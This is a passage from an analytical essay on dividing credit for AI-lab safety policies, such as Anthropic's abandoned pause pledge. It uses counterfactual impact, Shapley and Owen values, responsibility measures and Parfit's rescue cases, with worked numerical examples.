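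The pledge's yearly value is much harder to estimate. A pledge to pause does good only if it changes what the company does, and in GovAI's analysis, two researchers write that they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. The wording was also weaker than many people believed. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause. It also had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, extended the clause to cover a rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic could more easily avoid pausing for the last 16 of the 29 months.

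The pledge probably mattered most in the run-up to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against theft of the model and against people using it to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic counts forcing such work among the policy's past successes. But the threat of a pause also gave the company a reason to conclude that its models were not dangerous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A single yearly value for the whole period would hide these effects, so an evaluator would do better to estimate the months before and after October 2024 separately.

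Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. These promises began in February 2026 and need their own entry in the record. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions, but in the autumn Nathan Calvin of Encode still included the loss of the unilateral commitment in a list of complaints about the company. Mowshowitz reproduced the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

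### Effects that may outlast the pledge

The 29-month limit applies only to the direct benefits. Anthropic still has its ASL-3 safeguards and has promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. If the pledge was the reason it built them, some of the benefit continues. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to stop people stealing its models, so it might have built some of these safeguards without the pledge.

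The policy may also have changed other companies. GovAI counts 11 that have since adopted similar frameworks, and describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI rules. In 2024, TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the policy to put pressure on competitors and eventually to inspire binding regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described one way such pressure works. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but he was talking about responsible practices in general, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic's example spreads.

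To estimate the effect of Anthropic's policy, an evaluator would have to work out what everyone else would have done without it. METR would still have had its own framework to offer other companies. Governments would probably still have asked for some kind of commitment at the 2024 Seoul summit, where the major American AI companies promised to maintain and follow safety frameworks. Gallagher notes that xAI published its first full framework six months after a deadline it had set itself under those commitments. Some of the 11 companies would therefore probably have adopted a framework anyway, and Anthropic's example may only have led them to do so sooner.

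Credit also depends on which part of the policy spread. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide most of its content. According to Gallagher, Anthropic met SB 53 with a separate and much thinner document that attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. A group that helped Anthropic develop the framework has some claim to credit for the laws, but a group that only persuaded it to include a promise to pause has a much weaker one, because the laws do not require that promise.

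Some of the lasting effects may be bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made later trust and coordination harder, both with the company and between labs and governments. GovAI's researchers feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A claimant that credits the pledge with the 11 frameworks should also count any damage from the pledge's withdrawal.

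Anthropic slowed down later in 2026, though not because of the old pledge. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He called this a voluntary step "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This was a single delay that Anthropic did not promise to repeat, so it does not extend the 29 months.

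Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to its next AI model in a share-sale filing on 26 October, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. If so, two actions that campaigners might want to credit for the delay came too late to cause it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, a few days after a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The protest and the declaration could still have influenced Anthropic's decision, which Amodei announced on 30 November, to wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next one (Global News, *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*). People who criticized the company before October may also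 have contributed to the delay.

Even the length of the delay is uncertain. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But an evaluator has only the company's word for the dates.

### Before and after the decision

So far, B and C have each been counted as having no impact because either campaign would have been enough without the other. Nobody could have known that when the campaigns started. Suppose that, with the insider and A already in place, each campaign independently had a 60 per cent chance of persuading the lab. The chance that both would fail was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so the chance that at least one would succeed was 84 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for one campaign alone. Given that the other was running, each campaign therefore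 raised the chance of success by 24 percentage points, which is worth 24 units if the rule is worth 100.

The two sets of figures are consistent, as the four possible cases show.

| Case | Chance | Impact of B | Impact of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both campaigns would work | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| Only B's would work | 24% | 100 | 0 |
| Only C's would work | 24% | 0 | 100 |
| Neither would work | 16% | 0 | 0 |
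| Average over all cases | | 24 | 24 |

The invented lab turned out to be the first case, so B's impact was zero in hindsight, although 24 was correct as a forecast. A donor who wants to know what B changed needs the zero. Anyone judging whether it was sensible to fund B needs the 24, because B's donors could not choose which case they were in. An evaluator who looked only at the result would see a sound decision to run a second campaign as a waste of money whenever the first campaign worked.

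An evaluator may know that a real lab adopted the rule but not whether each campaign would have worked alone. The adoption rules out the last case. The other three had a combined chance of 84 per cent, so the chance that B was necessary is now 24 out of 84, or about 29 per cent. The best estimate of B's impact is therefore 29 units.

The forecasts don't add up to the total either. B and C each add 24 units, which sums to 48, but removing both would lose all 84. The figure of 24 also depends on whether the campaigns succeed or fail for the same reasons. If the lab gives in to both or to neither, the second campaign adds nothing. If they appeal to different people inside the lab, so that one tends to work where the other fails, the second could add as much as 40. A funder considering a second campaign should therefore ask how it differs from the first as well as how good it is.

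A forecast also has to allow for the policy ending early. In 2023, there was already reason not to assume that Anthropic's pledge would be permanent, because the document said that the framework "will evolve over time". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, as Gallagher recalls.

Suppose a funder thinks that a grant would bring a policy's adoption forward by three years, and that the policy has a one-in-five chance of ending at the close of each year. The policy is certain to exist in the first year, has an 80 per cent chance of existing in the second and a 64 per cent chance in the third, so the grant adds an expected 2.44 years of the policy rather than three. If the chance of ending is one in two each year, the grant adds only 1.75 years. It helps to write these chances down before the lab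 decides, because after Anthropic dropped its pledge it became hard to remember how likely that had seemed.

### Partial influence and ranges

Many contributors change a policy's wording or strength without being the reason it exists. When Anthropic published its first policy, it thanked METR (then called ARC Evals), saying that the group's expertise had been "instrumental" in designing Anthropic's evaluation procedures and that the group's framework had "inspired our approach". This is unusually specific for a company and is good evidence that METR influenced the content, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have had no policy without METR. To estimate METR's effect, an evaluator would need to know which tests Anthropic would have used instead and how much worse they would have been.

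Donors often don't get an estimate of what a lab would have done without the organization they are funding. In 2023, Giving What We Can listed METR's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic among the positive signs of METR's cost-effectiveness. It presented them as proof that labs would let an outside group test their models before release, which was a reasonable way to judge a young organization. But a partnership doesn't show how much a lab changed, if at all, and Giving What We Can did not estimate what either company would have done without METR.

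The method for partial influence is the same, except that the imagined world contains a weaker policy instead of none. Suppose that without A, the insider would have drafted the rule alone, a year later and without outside checks. That rule would have produced 14 units a year instead of 20, or 56 units over the four years left before the lab drops it. The real rule produced 100 units, so A's impact is 44.

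If a group changed only one clause, the evaluator should use the lifetime of that clause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept that promise in its original form. A spokesperson replied that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its policy did define which capabilities would call for ASL-4, though it no longer included the detailed warning tests. A nonprofit that had won only the original clause could claim about 13 months of direct benefit, less than half the life of the pledge to pause.

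All of these estimates are uncertain, and a single number doesn't show why. Suppose an evaluator returns to the original rule, worth 20 units a year for five years, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody else would have drafted it, a 30 per cent chance that another group would have drafted it two years later, and a 20 per cent chance that someone would have drafted it straight away. A's impact is 100, 40 or zero in those cases, and the average is 62. The evaluator should report 62 with a range from zero to 100, and explain that the impact depends on whether and when someone else would have drafted the rule, so that a reader who knows of another draft can correct the estimate.

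Ranges for different contributors depend on some of the same facts, so it is a mistake to estimate each one separately and then combine their best cases. If the insider could have written the rule without help, A's impact is zero while the insider's is still 100. If neither campaign would have succeeded alone, B and C both become necessary. It is safer to describe a few complete scenarios and estimate everyone's impact in each.

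Witnesses may also disagree. The insider might say that the lab would never have adopted the rule without A, while the lab's head of policy says it would have done so six months later anyway. At 20 units a year, A's impact is 100 if the insider is right and 10 if the head of policy is right. A funder who trusts them equally can decide using the average, 55, but should record both estimates, because a dated draft from inside the lab could later show who was right.

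## Computing shares that add up to the whole

Even if the insider and the head of policy agreed about A's counterfactual impact, a funder would still need a rule for splitting the 100 units of credit among four parties. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the best-known rule in 1953. He was studying what each player could expect to receive in a cooperative game, where players can gain by working together. He set out a few conditions that an answer should meet and proved that only one formula meets them all.

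### The formula

The calculation starts with a value function, v, which gives the value that would have resulted if only a given group of contributors had acted. In the invented example, v is 100 for any group that includes the insider, A and at least one of the two campaigns, and zero for every other group. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) uses a stricter definition, in which v is the amount a group can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. An evaluator of lab policies would normally assume that the missing parties did nothing, not that they worked against the group.

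Now imagine the contributors joining one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. The value may rise when someone joins, and the newcomer gets credit for the rise. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all the orders. For a contributor i, the formula is:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over every group S that lacks i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

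Here n is the number of contributors and s is the number of them in S. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 4! is 24 (0! is defined as 1). The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, join before i. The difference is what i adds by joining them.

In *Shapley values*, an explainer for the Effective Altruism Forum, Covarrubias loosely describes the Shapley value as an average of counterfactual impacts. It counts what an organization would have added to each smaller group of the others, as well as to all the others together, so a redundant contributor can still get some credit.

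### Four axioms

Four axioms uniquely determine this formula: efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that they need to apply only to the problem at hand, the smaller problems inside it, and the sums and differences of these.

Efficiency here means that the shares add up to the value of the whole result, not that money was spent well. The shares of the four contributors to the rule must therefore total 100 units, however many of them claim full credit.

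Symmetry means that two contributors get the same share if they would add the same amount to any group that has neither of them. B and C meet this condition, so they get equal shares even though B spent twice as much. The value function measures only what each campaign would have achieved. The insider and A also get equal shares, even though the insider risked a career and A wrote a document.

The null player axiom gives zero to anyone who would add nothing to any group. D would get zero even if it issued a press release claiming credit for the rule. Sobolev's *Shapley value* lists only three axioms because its version of efficiency already covers null players. Being a null player is a stricter condition than having no counterfactual impact. B had no counterfactual impact, but it isn't a null player, because its campaign would have been decisive if C had done nothing.

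Additivity applies when there are several results. An evaluator could divide credit for OpenAI's May reversal and its October concessions separately, add up each party's shares, and get the same totals as from treating both as one result. This works only if each group's value in the combined calculation is the sum of its values in the two separate ones. If the power to halt a release would have been worthless without nonprofit control, a group that could have won that power but not the reversal should get a value of zero for it.

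In *Shapley values* (2019), the researcher Nuño Sempere lists "order indifference" in place of additivity and suspects that people will find order indifference the most controversial property. The two properties are different. Suppose the insider acted first, followed by A, B and C, and an evaluator gave credit by that order. B would get all 100 units because its arrival completed the set, and C would get nothing. This division satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom. It fails only symmetry, because B and C are interchangeable but get different amounts.

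Sempere has a good practical reason for ignoring the order in which contributors act. He imagines a donor, Alice, who waits to give to a joint project until Bob has given, so that she can treat his donation as part of the background and claim credit for the whole project. A campaign could likewise wait for a lab insider to act, then claim all the credit for the lab's new rule. If credit went to whoever made the last necessary contribution, each group would gain by waiting for the others to act, and the rule might never pass.

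### The 24 orders

Four contributors can join in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. In each order, exactly one contributor is decisive, meaning that the rule becomes possible when that contributor joins. In the table, "I" stands for the insider.

| Decisive contributor | Orders | Number | Share of the 100 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider | ABCI, ACBI, BACI, BCAI, CABI, CBAI, ABIC, BAIC, ACIB, CAIB | 10 | 41.7 |
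| A | IBCA, ICBA, BICA, BCIA, CIBA, CBIA, IBAC, BIAC, ICAB, CIAB | 10 | 41.7 |
| B | IABC, AIBC | 2 | 8.3 |
| C | IACB, AICB | 2 | 8.3 |

B is decisive only when it joins third, after the insider and A but before C. The insider and A can come in either order, so this happens in 2 of the 24 orders, and B gets 2/24 of the 100 units, or 8.3. A is decisive in the six orders where it comes last and in the four where it comes third, after the insider and either B or C. A therefore gets 10/24 of the units, or 41.7.

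A quicker way to check these figures by hand is to average what a contributor adds at each group size, then average those results. This works because each possible group size carries equal weight, as Pinsent (2023) notes in his worked example in *Shapley values*. A adds nothing to an empty group or to any single contributor. It adds 100 to two of the three pairs it could join (the insider with B, and the insider with C), for an average of 66.7, and it adds 100 to the other three contributors together. The average of 0, 0, 66.7 and 100 is 41.7. For B, the four figures are 0, 0, 33.3 and 0, which average 8.3.

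The campaigns together get 16.7 units, although the lab needed one of them as much as it needed A. Their share is small because the lab could lose either one and still adopt the rule, but the Shapley value gives them some credit because B and C could have stopped the rule by both staying away. Shapley made a related point about traders who have too much of a good to sell. Under pure competition its price falls to zero, but two of the sellers could gain the advantage over the buyers by withdrawing from the market.

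### One lab and several interchangeable groups

The list so far has left out the lab, which made the decision. Suppose an evaluator adds it, and suppose that the rule needed only the lab's agreement and a draft that any one of n nonprofits could have supplied. The lab is then decisive unless it joins first, because by the time it joins, at least one nonprofit is waiting with a draft. There are n + 1 places in the order and the lab is equally likely to be in each of them, so:

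Lab's share = n ÷ (n + 1)

Each nonprofit's share = 1 ÷ [n × (n + 1)]

The second line follows from the first because the nonprofits split the remaining 1/(n + 1) equally, by symmetry. One can also derive it directly, since a nonprofit is decisive only if the lab comes first and that nonprofit comes second. With one nonprofit, the lab and the nonprofit each get half. With three, the lab gets 75 per cent and each nonprofit gets 8.3 per cent.

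Sempere gives an example of the same kind, in which an organization has one job to fill and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Filling the job produces 100 units of impact. He credits the organization with 85.71 units and each applicant with 2.38, and guesses that the organization's share is generally (n − 1)/n, which he says he has not proved. His figures are right for six applicants, but for seven they should be 87.5 and about 1.8. His guess also conflicts with his own smaller cases. He correctly gives the organization 75 units with three applicants and 50 with one, but his formula would give 66.7 and zero. The formula would be right if n counted the organization along with the applicants, which may explain the slip.

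Shapley's 1967 paper confirms the correction. In one of his models, some traders own right-hand gloves, others own left-hand gloves, and only a pair has value. His table gives the owner of the only right-hand glove 0.857 of a pair's value when six traders own left-hand gloves, and 0.875 when seven do.

Another of Shapley's models covers groups that are not all interchangeable. A landlord owns a cornfield, and the size of the crop depends on how many peasants work it. To find the landlord's share, Shapley put the landlord in each place in the order and averaged the crops that the peasants already there could produce. The same method works for a lab and four nonprofits that together achieve 100 units.

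| What the nonprofits add | Lab's share | Each nonprofit's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of them is enough for the whole 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Each adds 25 units | 50 | 12.5 |
| All four are necessary | 20 | 20 |

The lab's share varies from 20 to 80 across the rows, even though the same five parties achieved the same result in each. An evaluator who says only that four groups "worked with" a lab has not given enough information to divide the credit.

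### Sempere's argument for Shapley values

Sempere says he is "pretty confident" in the method, though he admits his enthusiasm is "on the verge of partisanship". He objects that counterfactual impacts can add up to more or less than the total impact, and that donors who rely on them can choose the wrong project.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. They can jointly fund project P, which needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value, or separately fund Q and R, which need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. P needs both donors, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units by funding it, compared with 10 for funding a separate project. If both maximize counterfactual impact, they will choose P and produce 5 fewer units in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so maximizing Shapley value leads them to the better choice. Sempere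 gives a larger example, in which 20 people can either each be indispensable to one project worth 100 units or each do something worth 10 units alone. The joint project gives each person a counterfactual impact of 100 but a Shapley value of only 5, while the separate projects produce 200 units in total.

This is a danger in AI policy, where a dozen groups might all join the coalition behind one rule because each expects to claim full credit for it. But Alice and Bob could also have avoided the mistake by comparing what they could achieve together under each plan, which doesn't require credit shares.

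Counterfactual impact assigns too little credit for simultaneous discoveries. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, and each would have done so without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Dividing by the number of people involved would have worked for Alice and Bob, but here it still gives zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them half the credit. Counterfactual impact can understate responsibility for harm in the same way. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it. The first release does all the damage, which he puts at 10 million units. None of the ten made any difference individually, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a million units of the harm.

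If the attorneys general of Delaware and California were the only two contributors to OpenAI's October concessions, each would have a Shapley value of half the credit, whether both were necessary or either would have been enough. An evaluator who could not find out which was true could still divide the credit, provided the two offices were interchangeable. This no longer works once there are other contributors. B and C, for example, would get 25 units each rather than 8.3 if the lab had needed both campaigns.

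### Simpler rules on the same example

Equal division gives each organization 25 units. It requires no judgement about who was necessary, so it takes little work and is hard to manipulate through clever argument. However, it assumes that every organization on the list contributed the same amount, so each share depends only on how many are listed. If D persuaded people to add it to the list, each of the others would drop to 20 units.

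An evaluator could also divide by spending. The three groups spent $3.5m in all, so A would get 57.1 units, B 28.6 and C 14.3. An auditor can check the spending figures in the groups' accounts. But the rule treats every dollar as equally effective, and the insider, who argued for the policy without a grant, gets nothing. Every group gets 28.6 units per million dollars, so a funder cannot use the shares to compare their cost-effectiveness. The rule also rewards waste. If A had spent $4m on the same draft, its share would have risen to 72.7 units.

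The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose another measure, the degree of responsibility, in *Responsibility and Blame*. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on the contributor. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. For the rule, the insider and A each have a degree of 1 because the rule already depended on each of them. B and C each have a degree of 1/2 because removing either one would make the other decisive.

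| | Insider | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual impact | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Shapley value | 41.7 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 100 |
| Equal division | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Division by spending | 0 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 100 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

The degrees add up to 3, and Chockler and Halpern's definition does not require them to add up to 1. Dividing each by 3 would produce shares of 33.3, 33.3, 16.7 and 16.7 per cent, but the definition gives no reason to treat the numbers as shares. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that the exact value of such a measure may mean little, although it can still rank causes by importance. For the invented rule, that ranking agrees with the Shapley value.

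Chockler and Halpern thought "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". They were uneasy that a lone voter who wins 1 to 0 and a voter on the winning side of a 100 to 99 result both have a degree of 1, because responsibility seems more spread out in the larger election. Halpern was already working on a version that used the Shapley value. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) later proposed estimating the blame of whole groups and then using the Shapley value to divide it among their members. In their example, 100 fishermen overfish a lake where the fish can survive only if fewer than ten fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects the fish to die whatever he does, so his individual blame is close to zero, even if the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit.

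One advantage of degree of responsibility over the Shapley value is that it can reflect which campaign actually persuaded the lab. Suppose the lab gave in to B before C's campaign had reached anyone involved in the decision, but C would have succeeded if B had been absent. The value function is the same as before, so B and C still have equal Shapley values. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that records whose rock hit, Billy's throw is not a cause and has a degree of zero. Suzy's degree is 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the evaluator may imagine Billy's accurate throw missing. This difference should matter to an evaluator who wants to recognize whoever persuaded the lab, but the evaluator would have to know how the lab reached its decision. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility,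 and Blame*, points out that the definition assumes the facts are known.

Some methods deliberately leave part of the result unassigned. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes one called average participation, which never blames anyone too much, but its shares don't add up to the whole. It divides what each possible group would have achieved among that group's members, then averages over all the groups. In the invented example, only three of the 15 possible groups would have got the policy change adopted, so the method would assign 20 of the 100 units. That might suit a court worried about punishing someone unfairly, but it is less useful to a funder who has to account for the entire result.

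### Sixteen values, and only one observed

The Shapley value requires a figure for every group that four contributors can form, which makes 16 including the empty group. Only the figure for all four together comes from what actually happened. The evaluator sets the empty group's figure to zero by measuring everything against what the lab would have done without any of the four. The remaining 14 figures are judgements about combinations that never occurred.

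The number of groups doubles with each new contributor. Ten contributors make 1,024 groups, and 20 make more than a million. Sempere built an online calculator for small cases and notes that a computer can estimate larger ones from a random sample, with more error if the sample is small. With either method, someone still has to judge what each group would have achieved.

It helps to describe the conditions in a sentence and derive the values from it. "The insider, and A, and either B or C" is enough to determine the values of all 16 groups in the example. A lab employee can confirm or correct that sentence but would struggle to do the same with a spreadsheet of 16 numbers. Partial influence needs one more sentence, as in the earlier case where the insider, without A, would have drafted a weaker rule worth 56 units. Additivity lets the evaluator divide the 56 units among the insider and the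 campaigns, divide the extra 44 among all four, and add the results. A's share comes to 18.3 units, compared with a counterfactual impact of 44.

The evaluator should then change one assumption at a time and see which shares move.

| Assumption | Insider | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original facts | 41.7 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| The insider could have written the same rule without A | 66.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
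| Without A, a weaker rule worth 56 | 55.7 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| C's campaign could not have helped | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Both campaigns were necessary | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C would have won 30 units elsewhere if the rule had no chance | 31.7 | 31.7 | 8.3 | 28.3 |

In the last row, C's share rises even though C did nothing more for the rule than before. It rises because C gave up something it could have achieved without the others to join them. Sempere gets a similar result for a charity that attracts $400,000 from a foundation, assuming the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on something half as good. The charity gets credit for some of the donation, but would get none if the foundation's alternative had been equally good.

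If several of these descriptions are plausible, the evaluator can weight each by its probability. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the original facts are right, 30 per cent that the insider could have written the rule without A, and 20 per cent that both campaigns were necessary. The weighted averages are 45.8 units for the insider, 25.8 for A and 14.2 for each campaign, which still add up to 100. Averaged degrees of responsibility may not add up to the whole. Chockler and Halpern call such an average the degree of blame when it is based on what someone believed before acting.

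Averaging also works for forecasts. When each campaign had an independent 60 per cent chance of persuading the lab, the expected value of the whole effort was 84 units. Averaging gives 31 of these units each to the insider and A, and 11 each to the campaigns. An evaluator who later learns that the lab adopted the rule, but not which campaigns would have worked alone, should scale these shares up to 36.9 and 13.1. B's share is then 13.1 units, while the best estimate of its counterfactual impact is 29.

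Some contributors make things worse, although Friedenberg and Halpern assume that a larger group can always do at least as well as a smaller one, since the extra members could stay out of the way. Suppose the insider and A could have won a rule worth 100 by themselves, but a hostile campaign annoyed the lab's leaders, who weakened the rule to one worth 80. The campaign's Shapley value is minus 6.7, and the insider and A get 43.3 each. An evaluator who never considers negative contributions will treat such a campaign as harmless at worst, and equal division would give it a third of the credit.

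The decimal places help check the arithmetic but shouldn't appear in a grant report. The report might give A's share as "about 25 units, but zero if the insider could have written the rule alone and about 40 if nobody else could".

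## Choosing who counts, and where shares mislead

Every share in these calculations depends on the list of four contributors. Shapley's proof allows only one division of credit for a given list, but the evaluator has to choose the list. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim (2023) called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation, but added in a footnote that this depends on earlier decisions, such as whether credit goes to groups or to individuals. When several organizations have worked on one lab, those decisions can move a lot of credit even when everyone agrees on the facts.

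### Splitting, merging and adding parties

Suppose A had been two organizations, one that researched the rule and one that wrote it, and the lab needed both. That makes five contributors, three of them necessary. B is decisive only when it joins fourth, just ahead of C. This happens in 6 of the 120 possible orders, so B gets 5 units, and C gets the same by symmetry. The insider and the two halves of A divide the other 90 equally. A's halves therefore get 60 units between them, up from 41.7, for the same work. Most of the increase comes from the insider, whose share falls from 41.7 to 30.

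Splitting raises A's share because the credit in each order goes to the party that completes the set, and that party is more likely to belong to A when A supplies two of the three necessary parties. A would get 70 units as three necessary groups and about 90 as ten. But splitting only helps A if both halves are necessary. If either could have drafted the rule without the other, their joint share would fall to 23.3 units.

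Redundant contributors gain by merging. If B and C became one campaign, it would be as necessary as the insider and A. Each of the three would get 33.3 units, so the merged campaign would get twice the combined share of B and C as separate organizations. If B and C stayed separate, the insider and A would lose by merging, since their joint share would fall from 83.3 to 66.7.

| How the evaluator draws the list | Insider | A, or its parts together | Campaigns together | Management |
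| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original four contributors | 41.7 | 41.7 | 16.7 | Not listed |
| A as two groups, both necessary | 30 | 60 | 10 | Not listed |
| A as two groups, either sufficient | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | Not listed |
| B and C as one campaign | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Not listed |
| Lab's management added | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The last row adds the people at the lab who approved the rule. They were necessary, so they get 30 units, and the insider and A drop to 30 each although neither did anything differently. The choice of parties also affects the shares for OpenAI's October concessions. If the concessions needed both attorneys general and OpenAI's board, the two offices together get two-thirds of the credit if the evaluator lists them separately, but only half if it lists them as "the regulators".

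It isn't obvious whether the lab's managers belong on the list. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, argues against dividing impact among the people involved. In its example, a donor can pay $100 to a person who delivers life-saving medicine, or $100 to a robot that delivers it. If people share credit and machines don't, the donor gets half the credit in the first case and all of it in the second, though the money and the life saved are the same. An evaluator who sees the managers as people who chose well will list them, while one who sees them as part of the situation that everybody else had to change will leave them out. A funder comparing nonprofits can reasonably leave managers out, since it will never give them a grant, but it should then do so for every lab.

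### Fixing the groups beforehand

The mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a way to deal with splitting in 1977. The evaluator first sorts the contributors into what *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) calls unions, with every contributor in exactly one. A union can have a single member. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains the rest as two steps. The first treats each union as one player and uses the Shapley value to divide the result among the unions. The second divides each union's share among its members. Written out for a contributor i:

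Owen value of i = the sum, over every set R of other unions and every set S of i's partners, of [r! × (m − r − 1)! ÷ m!] × [s! × (u − s − 1)! ÷ u!] × [v(R and S with i) − v(R and S)]

Here m is the number of unions, u is the number of members in i's union, r is the number of unions in R, and s is the number of partners in S. The formula is Shapley's average taken only over orders in which the members of each union arrive consecutively.

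If the two halves of A form a union, and the insider, B and C each stand alone, 48 of the 120 orders qualify. A's union gets 41.7 units, the same as A got as one organization, so A gains nothing by splitting. Each half gets 20.8. The insider still gets 41.7, and the campaigns still get 8.3 each.

The Owen value satisfies Shapley's four axioms, with symmetry applying among members of the same union. It adds a fifth, "component symmetry", under which two unions that would add the same amount to any set of other unions get the same total, however many members each has. A half that did no real work would get nothing under either the Owen value or the ordinary Shapley value, so A could never have gained by registering a shell organization.

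The method takes the groupings as given, and a careless grouping does as much harm as a careless list. Putting B and C in one union raises their joint share to 33.3 units, the same as if they had merged. Common control is a better test for a union than running the same kind of campaign. The two halves of A belong in a union if one board could have told both what to do. B and C both ran campaigns, but they answered to different people, so they don't belong in one. The evaluator should apply the test to the organizations as they stood before the lab decided, so that nobody can reorganize afterwards to get a larger share.

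Real coalitions also overlap, but by definition a player can belong to only one union. Encode, for example, cannot be in one union for its own legal brief and in another for the Not For Private Gain statement that Nathan Calvin signed. This problem mostly disappears if the players are pieces of work, like the entries in the record of contributors, because each piece can go in a single union even when the same people produced several. The evaluator can then add up each organization's part of the credit.

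### Parfit's rescue missions

Shares can mislead contributors who use them to decide what to do next, even if the list of contributors is well chosen. The best-known argument for this is in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The first mistake is the "Share-of-the-Total View", according to which each person who helps to produce a benefit produces an equal part of it.

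In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft with floodwater rising. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is 20 lives, more than the ten the fifth could save alone. But the other four would have saved all the miners anyway, so the fifth saves no additional miners and the ten other people die.

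In the Second Rescue Mission, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers work a lift together, and only four are available. One of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. That rescuer's share of the joint mission is 25 lives, so choosing by shares means leaving. The hundred then die, and fifty fewer people survive than if the rescuer had stayed.

Parfit tried to repair the view by also counting how each person's joining changes the others' shares. In the first mission, the fifth person's arrival cuts each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 20. Subtracting that from the newcomer's own 20 leaves zero, which is the right answer. In the second mission, by joining, the rescuer gives each of the other three a share of 25 lives that they would not otherwise have had. Adding those 75 lives to the rescuer's own 25 makes 100. Each of the four now counts as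 saving all hundred people, so the figures are counterfactual impacts rather than shares. Parfit concluded that people should choose the act that leads to the greatest benefit.

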